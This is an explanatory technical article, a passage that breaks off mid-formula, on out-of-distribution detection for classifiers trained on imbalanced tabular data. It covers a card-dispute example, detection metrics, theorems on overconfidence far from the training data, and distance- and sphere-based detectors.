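# Out-of-distribution detection for classifiers trained on imbalanced tabular data

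## Tables, rare classes and unfamiliar inputs: the basic ideas

A machine-learning classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even when the input belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection measures how unfamiliar each input is, so that the most unfamiliar ones can go to a person or a fallback rule. Much of the research uses photographs, but banks, hospitals and factories keep many of their records in tables, often with thousands of examples of one class and a handful of another. A detector for such data has to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from those that belong to a rare class.

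### A payment dispute of a third kind

Card companies have to work out why each disputed payment was disputed. In first-party fraud, the cardholder made the purchase and falsely denies it. In third-party fraud, a stranger used the card. A classifier trained on past cases of both can sort new ones. But if an honest customer disputes a charge for a parcel that never came, the classifier will wrongly label the dispute as one of the two frauds, because it has no label for legitimate disputes.

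Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues at Mastercard (2024) set up almost exactly this case in *DNN-GDITD*. They generated a synthetic table from a fraud dataset to preserve privacy, trained classifiers on the two frauds, and kept the legitimate disputes for the test. In a held-out-class test like this one, the experimenter leaves a class out of training and includes it at test time, which provides unfamiliar rows whose true class is known. Lee, Yu and Yu (2020) ran the same kind of test on four tables in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, holding out each class in turn.

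Each row of the payment table is one dispute, and each column is a feature, meaning a recorded property such as an amount. The table has 143,670 rows and 943 features. The training data are the labelled rows that fix the classifier's behaviour, and the test data are other rows, kept aside to measure it. Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of training rows per class. For every 8 first-party frauds the table holds 46 third-party frauds and 46 legitimate disputes, so first-party fraud is the rare class, at about 15% of the fraud rows, and third-party fraud the common one. (Other names for these are minority or tail class, and majority or head class.)

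The layers of a neural network first turn a row's features into another list of numbers, 128 of them in Chudasama and colleagues' networks. The space of all such lists is the latent space, and training tends to bring rows of one class close together in it. The last layer then computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. For example, raw scores of 2 for third-party fraud and 0 for first-party fraud give probabilities of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%, and 12%. The two always add up to 100%, so there is no probability left for the row belonging to neither class.

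Some newer classifiers, such as TabPFN, are pretrained and need no training on the user's own table. These in-context models take the table's labelled rows as part of their input and use them to predict the classes of new rows, so the labelled rows serve as training data.

### Unknown, new or merely rare

A legitimate dispute comes from an unknown class. A third-party fraud at a merchant absent from the training data comes from a known class but a new population. A first-party fraud at a familiar merchant comes from a known class and a known population, and may look unusual only because the classifier had so few examples of its kind. All three can produce a low-confidence prediction or lie far from most of the training rows.

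The detector should flag a row from an unknown class, because no label on the list is right. It should let a row from a rare known class through, because the right label is on the list and the rare class may well be the one the company built the classifier to find. Chudasama and colleagues argue that scarcity makes the two hard to tell apart, since a model with few examples of a class cannot learn its distinctive features well. They cite a self-driving car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Yellow is the light that cars encounter least often, and the moon was not in the training data.

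Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag inputs from new populations. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the standard terms semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the list of classes does not. Most detection work targets semantic shift. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, want a detector to accept known-class rows from new merchants or users and flag only unknown classes, which makes sense for a service that regularly takes on new merchants. For intensive-care patients, however, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, count a new age group as something to flag, because a model developed mostly on young people may not be reliable for the elderly.

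Yang and colleagues accommodate both by proposing that a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. In most tasks that means unknown classes, but in high-risk medicine it may mean anything that departs from the training data. The criterion seems right, but applying it requires checking whether the particular classifier's predictions are still reliable for the new group.

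In the broad usage, an in-distribution (ID) row comes from one of the classes and populations in the training data, however few rows they had there, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) row comes from a class or population that was absent. Azizmalayeri and colleagues further separate near-OOD rows, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD rows, which differ plainly. For instance, they split one hospital dataset by age to get near-OOD rows, and used a different dataset for far-OOD rows. Some studies use the term OOD without involving a detector. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes its OOD rows from a held-out domain and measures how much predictive performance the classifier loses on them.

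Outlier detection is one of two related tasks that can also be confused with out-of-distribution detection. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, it examines a whole dataset at once and picks out the observations that differ markedly from the majority. It needs no class labels and has no separate training stage. On the fraud table, it could well pick out first-party frauds simply because they are rare.

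The other related task is detecting ordinary mistakes. If the classifier labels a third-party fraud as first-party, it has made a mistake on an ID row, which is a familiar input. A fraud at a new merchant comes from a new population, but the classifier may still label it correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treat the two tasks as separate problems, though they try the same score on both. The two tasks are usually evaluated with the same measure, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other. In the formulas in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), only the label differs, marking wrong predictions for one task and outliers for the other.

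### Score, threshold, referral

The detector computes a novelty score for each row, higher for less familiar rows, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system returns the classifier's prediction. If it is at or above the threshold, the system withholds the prediction and refers the row to a human reviewer or a fallback rule. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, urge researchers to treat the score as an input to a decision about discarding the prediction. The threshold determines which predictions users see, but it is hard to choose without knowing what the unfamiliar rows will look like.

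The simplest score is the classifier's own highest softmax probability, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging an input when it is low. This method is commonly called the softmax baseline or maximum softmax probability (MSP). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also gave "out-of-distribution detection" its name, and the baseline remained hard to beat. Subtracting the highest probability from one gives a novelty score, so the dispute with 88% for third-party fraud scores 0.12.

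Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that the probabilities were accurate. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%, partly because the exponential in the softmax grows quickly. The baseline can still work because it needs only the order of the scores. A randomly chosen real digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image nine times in ten. The figure was 95% when the unfamiliar inputs were news stories on twelve subjects kept out of training, and 75% when they were posts from five held-out internet discussion groups.

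### Measuring a detector on ten rows

Suppose a test set contains ten disputes and the detector is the softmax baseline. The scores here are fictional. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 50%, so no novelty score exceeds 0.5. Row D counts as in-distribution under Wu and colleagues' rule.

| Row | Dispute | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | legitimate | OOD | 0.45 |
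| B | first-party fraud (rare class) | ID | 0.40 |
| C | legitimate | OOD | 0.35 |
| D | third-party fraud, new merchant | ID | 0.30 |
| E | third-party fraud | ID | 0.22 |
| F | third-party fraud | ID | 0.15 |
| G | legitimate | OOD | 0.10 |
| H | third-party fraud | ID | 0.06 |
| I | third-party fraud | ID | 0.03 |
| J | third-party fraud | ID | 0.01 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of positive rows that the detector labels positive, against the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of negative rows that it wrongly labels positive, as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random OOD row gets a higher novelty score than a random ID row. Three OOD rows and seven ID rows make 21 pairs. Row A outscores all seven ID rows, C outscores six and G outscores three,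 so the AUROC is 16/21, or 76%. Random guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rule of thumb, which they call debatable, rates 70% to 80% as fair. If row D counted as OOD, as a new patient group does in the hospital study, the AUROC would rise to 79% without any change in the scores.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD rows as the positives, recall is the same as the TPR, the share of OOD rows that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged rows that are OOD. A common way to compute the area, used by *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn, is to average the precision over the steps at which recall rises. Going down the table, recall rises at A, C and G, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7. The average is 70%.

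Whether 70% is good depends on what guessing would earn. If the scores were random, the flagged rows would contain OOD rows in the same proportion as the whole test set, wherever the threshold stood. Precision would hover around 3/10, and the area under a flat line at 30% is 30%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, state the general rule: with P positives and N negatives, guessing earns P / (P + N). (In a set of ten, lucky hits near the top push the average for random scores up to about 45%. With thousands of rows the excess all but vanishes.)

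Saito and Rehmsmeier also show how much precision changes when only the ratio of positives to negatives changes. Their example classifier catches 60% of positives and raises false alarms on 40% of negatives. Its precision is 60% on ten positives and ten negatives, but 33% on five positives and fifteen negatives. This imbalance is between positives and negatives in the test set and does not depend on how many training rows each known class had.

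If we instead treat the ID rows as the positives and rank the table from the bottom up, the same ten scores give an AUPR of 90%, against a guessing level of 70%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that use each convention, and some that don't specify one. The choice changes AUPR and the measures that fix one threshold, but not AUROC.

The best known of these is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a TPR of 95%. Lower is better, but the number depends on which class is positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID rows wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD rows. Catching at least 95% of three rows means catching all three, down to G. The detector then also flags B, D, E and F, which are four of the seven ID rows (57%). *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural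 Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD rows wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the ID rows. A detector that accepts all seven frauds also accepts C and G, which are two of the three OOD rows (67%).

Lee and colleagues instead report the true-negative rate (TNR) at 85% TPR. TNR is one minus FPR at the same threshold, so higher is better. When ID is the positive class, TNR is the share of OOD rows that the detector flags while still accepting 85% of ID rows. In this example, the detector can meet that requirement by accepting six of the seven frauds. It wrongly flags row B, the only first-party fraud in the set, and correctly flags A and C, for a TNR of 67%. In the Mastercard table, first-party fraud makes up 14.8% of the fraud rows. If the test set keeps that proportion, a detector could refer every first-party fraud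 to a reviewer and still meet the 85% requirement.

The guessing levels matter most when the test set has very few ID rows or very few OOD rows. Lee and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on Shuttle, a public table with seven classes. In one run its AUROC was 0.00, the worst possible, which means it ranked practically every OOD row as more familiar than every ID row. Its AUPR in that run was still 99.24%, because ID was the positive class and ID rows made up nearly the whole test set. For the same baseline on the payment disputes, Chudasama and colleagues report an AUROC of 48.43%, slightly worse than guessing, and an AUPR of 86.12%.

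## Mathematical results on why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

### No entry for "none of these"

The softmax baseline can work only if unfamiliar rows get low top probabilities, and the softmax function does not ensure that they do. It divides 100% among the known classes based only on the differences between their raw scores. Raw scores of −50 and −52 might suggest that neither class fits, yet they give the same 88% and 12% as raw scores of 2 and 0.

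A two-class classifier with a single feature x and raw scores of x and −x gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). This is 50% at x = 0, 88% at x = 1 and 99.9999998% at x = 10. If x is a length in centimetres and a clerk enters a one-centimetre item in millimetres, the recorded value is 10 instead of 1. The row's novelty score then falls from 0.12 to almost zero, so the softmax baseline ranks the faulty row as more familiar than the correct one.

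### Scaling a row outward

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network behaves like this example. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. A unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network computes one linear formula plus a constant. The units have finitely many on-off patterns, so the space of possible rows divides into finitely many regions with one formula each. Every region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

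Multiplying all the features of a row by a growing factor α moves the row outward along a straight line. The row cannot leave a convex region and later re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some α it stays in one region. There, the raw score of each class is α times a weighted sum of the original features, plus a constant. The gaps between the scores therefore grow linearly with α, and the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class approaches one.

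The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, since their scores would then rise together. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this. The result holds for almost every starting row, except in directions where the leading classes tie. The theorem also requires features that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. In a table, columns with no natural maximum, such as payment amounts, meet this requirement, but percentages do not.

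Changing how the softmax function treats the scores does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax, which only makes the high confidence start further away. A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem because its raw scores are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training rows. Far from every bump, all scores are close to zero, so the probabilities are close to equal. Hein and colleagues gave a formula for the distance at which this happens, and called a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

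In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) partly solved the problem of overconfidence far from the training data. They replaced the network's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights and averaged the predictions. In effect, this divides the raw score by a quantity that also grows with distance from the data, so the confidence levels off below 100%. Doing this in the last layer alone is enough. The proof covers only two classes, but experiments support the method for more.

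In the one-feature example, the gap between the raw scores is 2x. The table shows the confidence of the original classifier, the confidence with a temperature of 10, and the confidence when a Gaussian weight with mean 2 and variance 1 replaces the fixed weight of 2.

| Classifier | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Temperature of 10 | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
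| Gaussian weight | 84% | 96% | 96% |

A detector depends on the order of the scores, and the mistyped row still ranks as the more familiar one when the ceiling on confidence is 96% instead of 100%. Raising the variance lowers the ceiling, but it also lowers the confidence on ordinary rows, as Kristiadi and colleagues warn. With many weights, the variance can be larger in directions where training rows are scarce, which may put unfamiliar rows in the right order, although the theorem guarantees only the ceiling.

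### One wrong column, several networks

Data-entry errors rarely multiply every column at once. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, scaled a single feature and left the rest of the row unchanged. They wanted to explain why uncertainty measures had failed to identify unfamiliar patients in medical tables, including measures that combine the outputs of separately trained networks (an ensemble) or of one network run repeatedly with random units switched off.

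Their theorem covers four measures:

- the highest softmax probability
- class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities differ
- predictive entropy, which is how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the classes
- mutual information, which isolates the part of that entropy due to disagreement between the networks

As the feature grows, each measure approaches a fixed value. By the same argument about regions, the row eventually stays in one region of each network. If every raw score there has a non-zero slope in every feature, the scores all tend to plus or minus infinity. The softmax function flattens out at such extremes, so each network's probabilities approach fixed values. The four measures depend only on these probabilities and their average over finitely many networks, so they level off too.

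The fixed level can be confident or uncertain. For a single network it is usually confident, because the probability of one class tends to one unless several classes have the same slope. But if one of two networks ends up certain of first-party fraud and the other of third-party fraud, their average is 50% for each, the highest possible uncertainty, and a detector using entropy would rightly flag the row. If both end up certain of the same fraud, the row looks entirely familiar. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it does not prove that an ensemble will miss distant rows. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that diverse ensembles could in theory succeed but say they often fail in practice. In their plots of an artificial two-feature dataset, a standard ensemble had large open-ended areas of constant certainty, and an ensemble trained for diversity had fewer.

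The requirement that the slopes be non-zero fails, for example, where a boundary between two classes runs parallel to the scaled feature, so that changing that feature never changes the prediction. In one of the plots, about 6% of the points violated this requirement. The theorem does not cover categorical columns, because a merchant category or a blood type cannot grow towards infinity.

### Trees and in-context models

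Many classifiers for tables are decision trees or combinations of them. A tree splits the rows at thresholds until each row lands in a leaf, and its class probabilities are the class shares among the training rows in that leaf. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, point out that the outermost leaves extend without limit. Suppose that the last split on the payment amount is at $500, and the leaf above it holds 19 third-party frauds and one first-party fraud. A dispute over $600 and one over $6 million then both get 95% for third-party fraud. A random forest averages many trees, so its probabilities level off as well. (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, describe a similar limit in trees that predict numbers, whose predictions cannot go beyond the training values.)

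Whether a tree is overconfident far from the data therefore depends on the mix of classes in its outer leaves. Dey and colleagues expect overconfidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests the opposite for gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, because unfamiliar rows presumably end up in mixed leaves, where uncertainty is higher. Both can be right, since the mix varies from tree to tree. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020), a measure of the disagreement between several boosted models detected unfamiliar rows far better than total uncertainty did, on a wide range of tables. Disagreement also stays constant beyond the last split, but it can be high there.

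Dey and colleagues propose replacing the constant shares with bell-shaped densities and adding a small constant for every class. Far from the data, the densities approach zero, the constants cancel out, and the prediction approaches the class prior, the share of each class in the training data.

Wu and colleagues derive a similar fallback for an idealised in-context model. Their predictor takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows. A row's vote has a weight β, which is at most 1 and shrinks towards zero with distance, and the prior has a fixed weight α:

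probability of class y = (α × prior of y + total β of the rows in class y) / (α + total β of all rows)

When every labelled row is far away, the β terms vanish and only the prior remains. Their Proposition 2 bounds the confidence above by c + (1 − c) × nβ / (α + nβ), where c is the largest prior, n is the number of labelled rows and β is taken at the nearest labelled row. For two equally likely classes, 1,000 labelled rows and α = 1, the bound is 95% when β is 0.01 and 55% when β is 0.0001. The bound does not depend on the distant row's true class, so confidence falls for a known fraud at a very unusual merchant just as it does for a legitimate dispute.

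Class imbalance makes the fallback to the prior less useful for detecting unfamiliar rows. If the prior matches the class proportions in the Mastercard fraud rows, any sufficiently distant row gets an 85% probability of third-party fraud. The softmax baseline would then rank that row as more familiar than a first-party fraud that the classifier identifies with 80% confidence. Real in-context models can also do the reverse of the idealised one and become more confident on rows far from the labelled ones, as Wu and colleagues found on three of their tables.

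### Familiar-looking rows from unknown classes

All of these results concern distant rows. We can infer little about near-OOD rows from a theorem about what happens as α grows. For example, an honest dispute over a missing parcel may have an ordinary amount, date and merchant.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a classifier learns what separates its known classes from each other, but nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from everything else. Softmax probabilities measure doubt about which known label fits, and distances in latent space measure whether the learned features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish two types of fraud might learn to use the shipping address. It could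 then confidently classify an honest dispute as first-party fraud because the parcel was going to the cardholder's own address.

The experiments use images and text. In a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so a distance-based detector barely distinguished dogs from the known classes (AUROC 54%). A detector can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. When a photograph shows several known objects, its label is uncertain, and the AUROC for separating such photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 60%.

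Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on the latent features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. They call its remaining error irreducible. On a difficult near-OOD test, this error stayed above 5% even for their largest pretrained model. That is good evidence that the information separating the two groups is hard to extract, but a non-linear classifier might extract more of it. Some of their text evidence is also open to dispute. A classifier of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a detector meant to flag only unknown classes should accept them.

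Wu and colleagues reach a related result for tables by analysing a distance that uses only the directions that separate the known classes. Under their assumptions, this distance has an AUROC of exactly 50% if an unknown class differs from the known classes only in columns irrelevant to the known labels.

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. One is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to measure the uncertainty in the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the network is trained on more familiar data, so the detector can get worse.

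A third option is to drop the classifier, model the density of the familiar data, and flag inputs where that density is low. Li and colleagues object that the right score also depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones an equally wide curve around 2. Scoring by the true density of the familiar values flags both tails and has an AUROC of 86%. Flagging only high values raises the AUROC to 92%. This loss is modest, and avoiding it requires knowing which side the unfamiliar values will fall on. Without that knowledge, flagging both tails seems sensible.

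The paper makes a strong case against expecting any guarantee from a classifier's outputs, but a proxy can still be useful. Li and colleagues note that the softmax baseline remains highly competitive on image benchmarks, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. *CORE* (2026) addresses the problem by separating the part of the latent features that carries the classifier's confidence from the part that indicates membership in the training data. Most distance-based detectors mix the two. Separating them could recover information that the classifier has kept but does not use for its labels, though it cannot recover a difference that the network never encoded.

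### When detection is learnable at all

Even a detector that ignores the classifier has only ID rows to learn from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when those rows are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID rows, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration. No algorithm can do this if all combinations are allowed. Where ID and OOD rows overlap, the best decision depends on how common OOD rows will be, which cannot be learned from the training data.

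Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible rows is finite. A table with only categorical columns meets this condition, but 30 yes-or-no columns allow more than a billion possible rows. The theorem guarantees success only with enough training data, which may be far more than is available. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

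Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and disprove a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. If ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all OOD values sit at a single point in that range, no amount of ID data is enough to identify that point. In the general case without overlap, if a share α of test rows is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When 10% of rows are OOD, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every row.

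OOD detection is easier if a gap of known minimum width separates ID rows from OOD rows. A detector can then accept only rows that are less than that distance from a training row. It never accepts an OOD row, and its false alarms become rarer with more training rows. If the ID data also lie within a region of known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many training rows are enough. Near-OOD detection, where there is no such gap, is learnable if the density of either the ID or the OOD rows changes smoothly, with a known limit on how abruptly, because few rows can then lie right at the border between the two.

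These guarantees average the error over all ID rows, so a detector can have a low average error, or a TPR of 85%, while rejecting every row of a rare class. Balls around a few training rows may well leave most of a rare class uncovered.

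## How distances and spheres mark the edge of the training data

A detector that accepts only rows close to the training data can measure closeness as the distance to a class centre, to individual training rows, or to the centre of a sphere fitted around a class. Researchers usually measure these distances in the latent space of a neural network, where f(x) is the list of d numbers that the network computes from row x.

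### Distance to a class centre

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, started from a finished softmax network. (Kimin Lee, the lead author, is not the Dongha Lee who led the held-out-class tests on four tables.) They ran the training data through the network and averaged the latent vectors of each class to get its centre μ_c. Then they measured how the vectors vary around their own class centres and pooled the results over all classes into one covariance matrix Σ. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

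M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ expresses each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the vectors' horizontal and vertical components are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 respectively. A row three units to the right of the centre then scores 3²/3² = 1, and a row three units above the centre scores 3²/1² = 9.

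With 128 latent features, Σ has 8,256 distinct entries to estimate. *Igeood* (2022), another detector for neural networks, notes that the matrix often has no inverse, so practitioners use a pseudo-inverse instead. The pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training vectors do not vary. If a unit in the last layer is off for every training row but on for an unfamiliar row, that difference adds nothing to the distance.

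The method assumes that the latent vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) and that all classes share the covariance Σ. Kimin Lee and colleagues justify this with a link to the softmax function. Under the assumption, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c proportional to β_c × exp(−½ × squared distance to μ_c), where β_c is how common the class is. Multiplying out the squared distance produces the term f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x), which is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. What remains is linear in f(x):

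raw score of class c = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log β_c

This is an ordinary softmax layer. The term that cancels is the one that grows when a row moves far away in any direction, and the Mahalanobis distance keeps it. When a row moves outward along a straight line through a ReLU network, its latent vector eventually grows in proportion, so M(x) grows with the square of the scaling factor while the softmax confidence approaches 100%. (The exception is a direction to which the latent features do not respond.)

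Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on classes that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Kimin Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class centre was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This is good evidence that the centres are well placed, but a detector depends on the outer edges of each class, which hardly affect accuracy.

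For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the softmax baseline separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 89.9%. The Mahalanobis distance raised this to 93.9%. Nudging each input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance and combining distances from several layers of the network together raised it to 99.1%. The researchers trained a small classifier on validation samples to weight the layers. Dongha Lee and colleagues left such additions out of their comparison on tabular data because they assumed that no OOD rows would be available before deployment.

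### Distance to the k-th nearest training row

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the class centres and the Gaussian assumption. They divide each latent vector by its length and store the resulting z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖ for the training data. The novelty score of a new input is the distance from its z(x) to the k-th nearest stored vector. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple way to set the threshold by computing the same distance for each of n reference inputs, sorting the distances and choosing a false-alarm rate α. With 1,000 inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.

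This score gives a rough estimate of density. A ball around the input that reaches its k-th neighbour contains k of the n training vectors, so the density there is about k / (n × volume of the ball). Using the score to detect unfamiliar rows assumes that they fall where the training vectors are sparse. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance gives the same decisions as the optimal rule for the estimated density if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region.

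The user has to choose k. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes with roughly a thousand training images each. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell to 10.

Dividing each latent vector by its length reduced FPR95 (here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. Familiar images tend to have longer latent vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. But after the division, the score no longer keeps growing with distance as the Mahalanobis score does. As a row moves outward in input space, the direction of its latent vector in a ReLU network settles, so its nearest-neighbour distance levels off, much as the uncertainty measures do in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem.

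On a conventionally trained ImageNet network, FPR95 was 54.7% for the nearest-neighbour detector, 67.0% for the softmax baseline and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance also did worse than nearest neighbours on an ImageNet network trained differently (63.2% against 38.5%). Sun and colleagues attribute that result to the Gaussian assumption, which becomes less plausible with so many classes. A statistical test they ran also rejected normality for the vectors of each class, but with a large sample such a test can reject normality because of slight departures from it. On CIFAR-10 the nearest-neighbour detector was again better on average (29.2% against 37.9%), although the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets. It wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photographs of places, compared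 with 48%.

### The smallest sphere around one class

An ordinary classifier has training rows on both sides of its boundary. With only one class, as Tax and Duin (2001) point out, the data support the boundary from the inside only, so it is hard to decide how tightly it should fit. Their support vector data description (SVDD) settles the matter by looking for the smallest sphere that contains most of the class. In *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), Tax and Duin aim for a boundary that covers the class without including unnecessary space. The sphere has a centre c and a radius R, and for n training rows SVDD solves:

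minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i, subject to ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The slack ξ_i measures how far row i falls outside the sphere, and ν sets the penalty for leaving rows out. With 100 rows and ν = 0.05, the penalty is 1/(0.05 × 100) = 0.2 per unit of slack. Reducing R² by one small unit takes one unit off the objective but adds 0.2 units for each row outside, so shrinking the sphere lowers the objective as long as fewer than five rows are outside. In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of training rows outside the sphere.

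The mapping φ comes from a kernel, a similarity function that the user chooses. A sphere in the mapped space can correspond to an irregular boundary around the original rows. The method works well only if the mapping makes the class compact.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, let a neural network learn the mapping. Their method, Deep SVDD, has a version with an explicit soft radius and a simpler version that pulls all the training rows towards a fixed centre:

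minimise (1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

W denotes the network's weights, W_l denotes the weights of layer l, and the λ term penalizes large weights. The novelty score is the squared distance to c.

A learned mapping can satisfy this objective without learning anything about the data. If every weight is zero, the network gives the same output for every row, and if c equals that output, the objective is zero. Every later row then gets a novelty score of zero too. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they identify three ways it can happen:

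- Training may adjust c along with the weights, so the network and the centre can simply meet at a constant. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c in advance, at the network's average output just before Deep SVDD training begins.
- A layer may have bias terms, which are constants added to its weighted sums. With the weights at zero, suitable biases produce c for every row, so Deep SVDD leaves them out.
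- A unit's output may have an upper or lower limit other than zero. Large weights can push the unit to that limit for every training row, so that it acts as a bias term. ReLU units avoid this because their only limit is zero.

These rules prevent the easy ways for the network to produce a constant output, but they do not ensure that it keeps the features needed for detection. Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on one class of images at a time. It clearly outperformed its competitors on handwritten digits, but the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. When trained on frogs, for instance, the simpler version of Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 67.7%, compared with 74.9% for kernel density estimation, a much older method.

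### One sphere per class: Deep-MCDD

Deep SVDD ignores class labels. Dongha Lee and colleagues extended it to several classes in Deep-MCDD (deep multi-class data description), which learns one latent space with a separate sphere for each of K classes. Their first objective, for N training rows, was:

minimise Σ_k [ R_k² + (1/(νN)) Σ_i max{0, α_ik (‖f(x_i) − c_k‖² − R_k²)} ]

The indicator α_ik is 1 if row i belongs to class k and −1 otherwise. A row therefore incurs a penalty for lying outside its own class's sphere or inside another's. Rows from other known classes thus help constrain each boundary from the outside, but only where those classes lie.

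The weights, centres and radii are difficult to adjust by the same gradient steps because they have different scales, so Dongha Lee and colleagues had to alternate between updating the network and updating the spheres. The objective also permits a collapse. It reaches its lowest possible value, zero, if all the centres coincide, all the radii are zero and the network sends every row to the common centre. Lee and colleagues still got useful detectors from this version of the method, so training does not always collapse.

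For the main version of Deep-MCDD, they replaced each sphere with an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread σ_k in every direction around its centre μ_k. The probability density of a latent vector under class k is:

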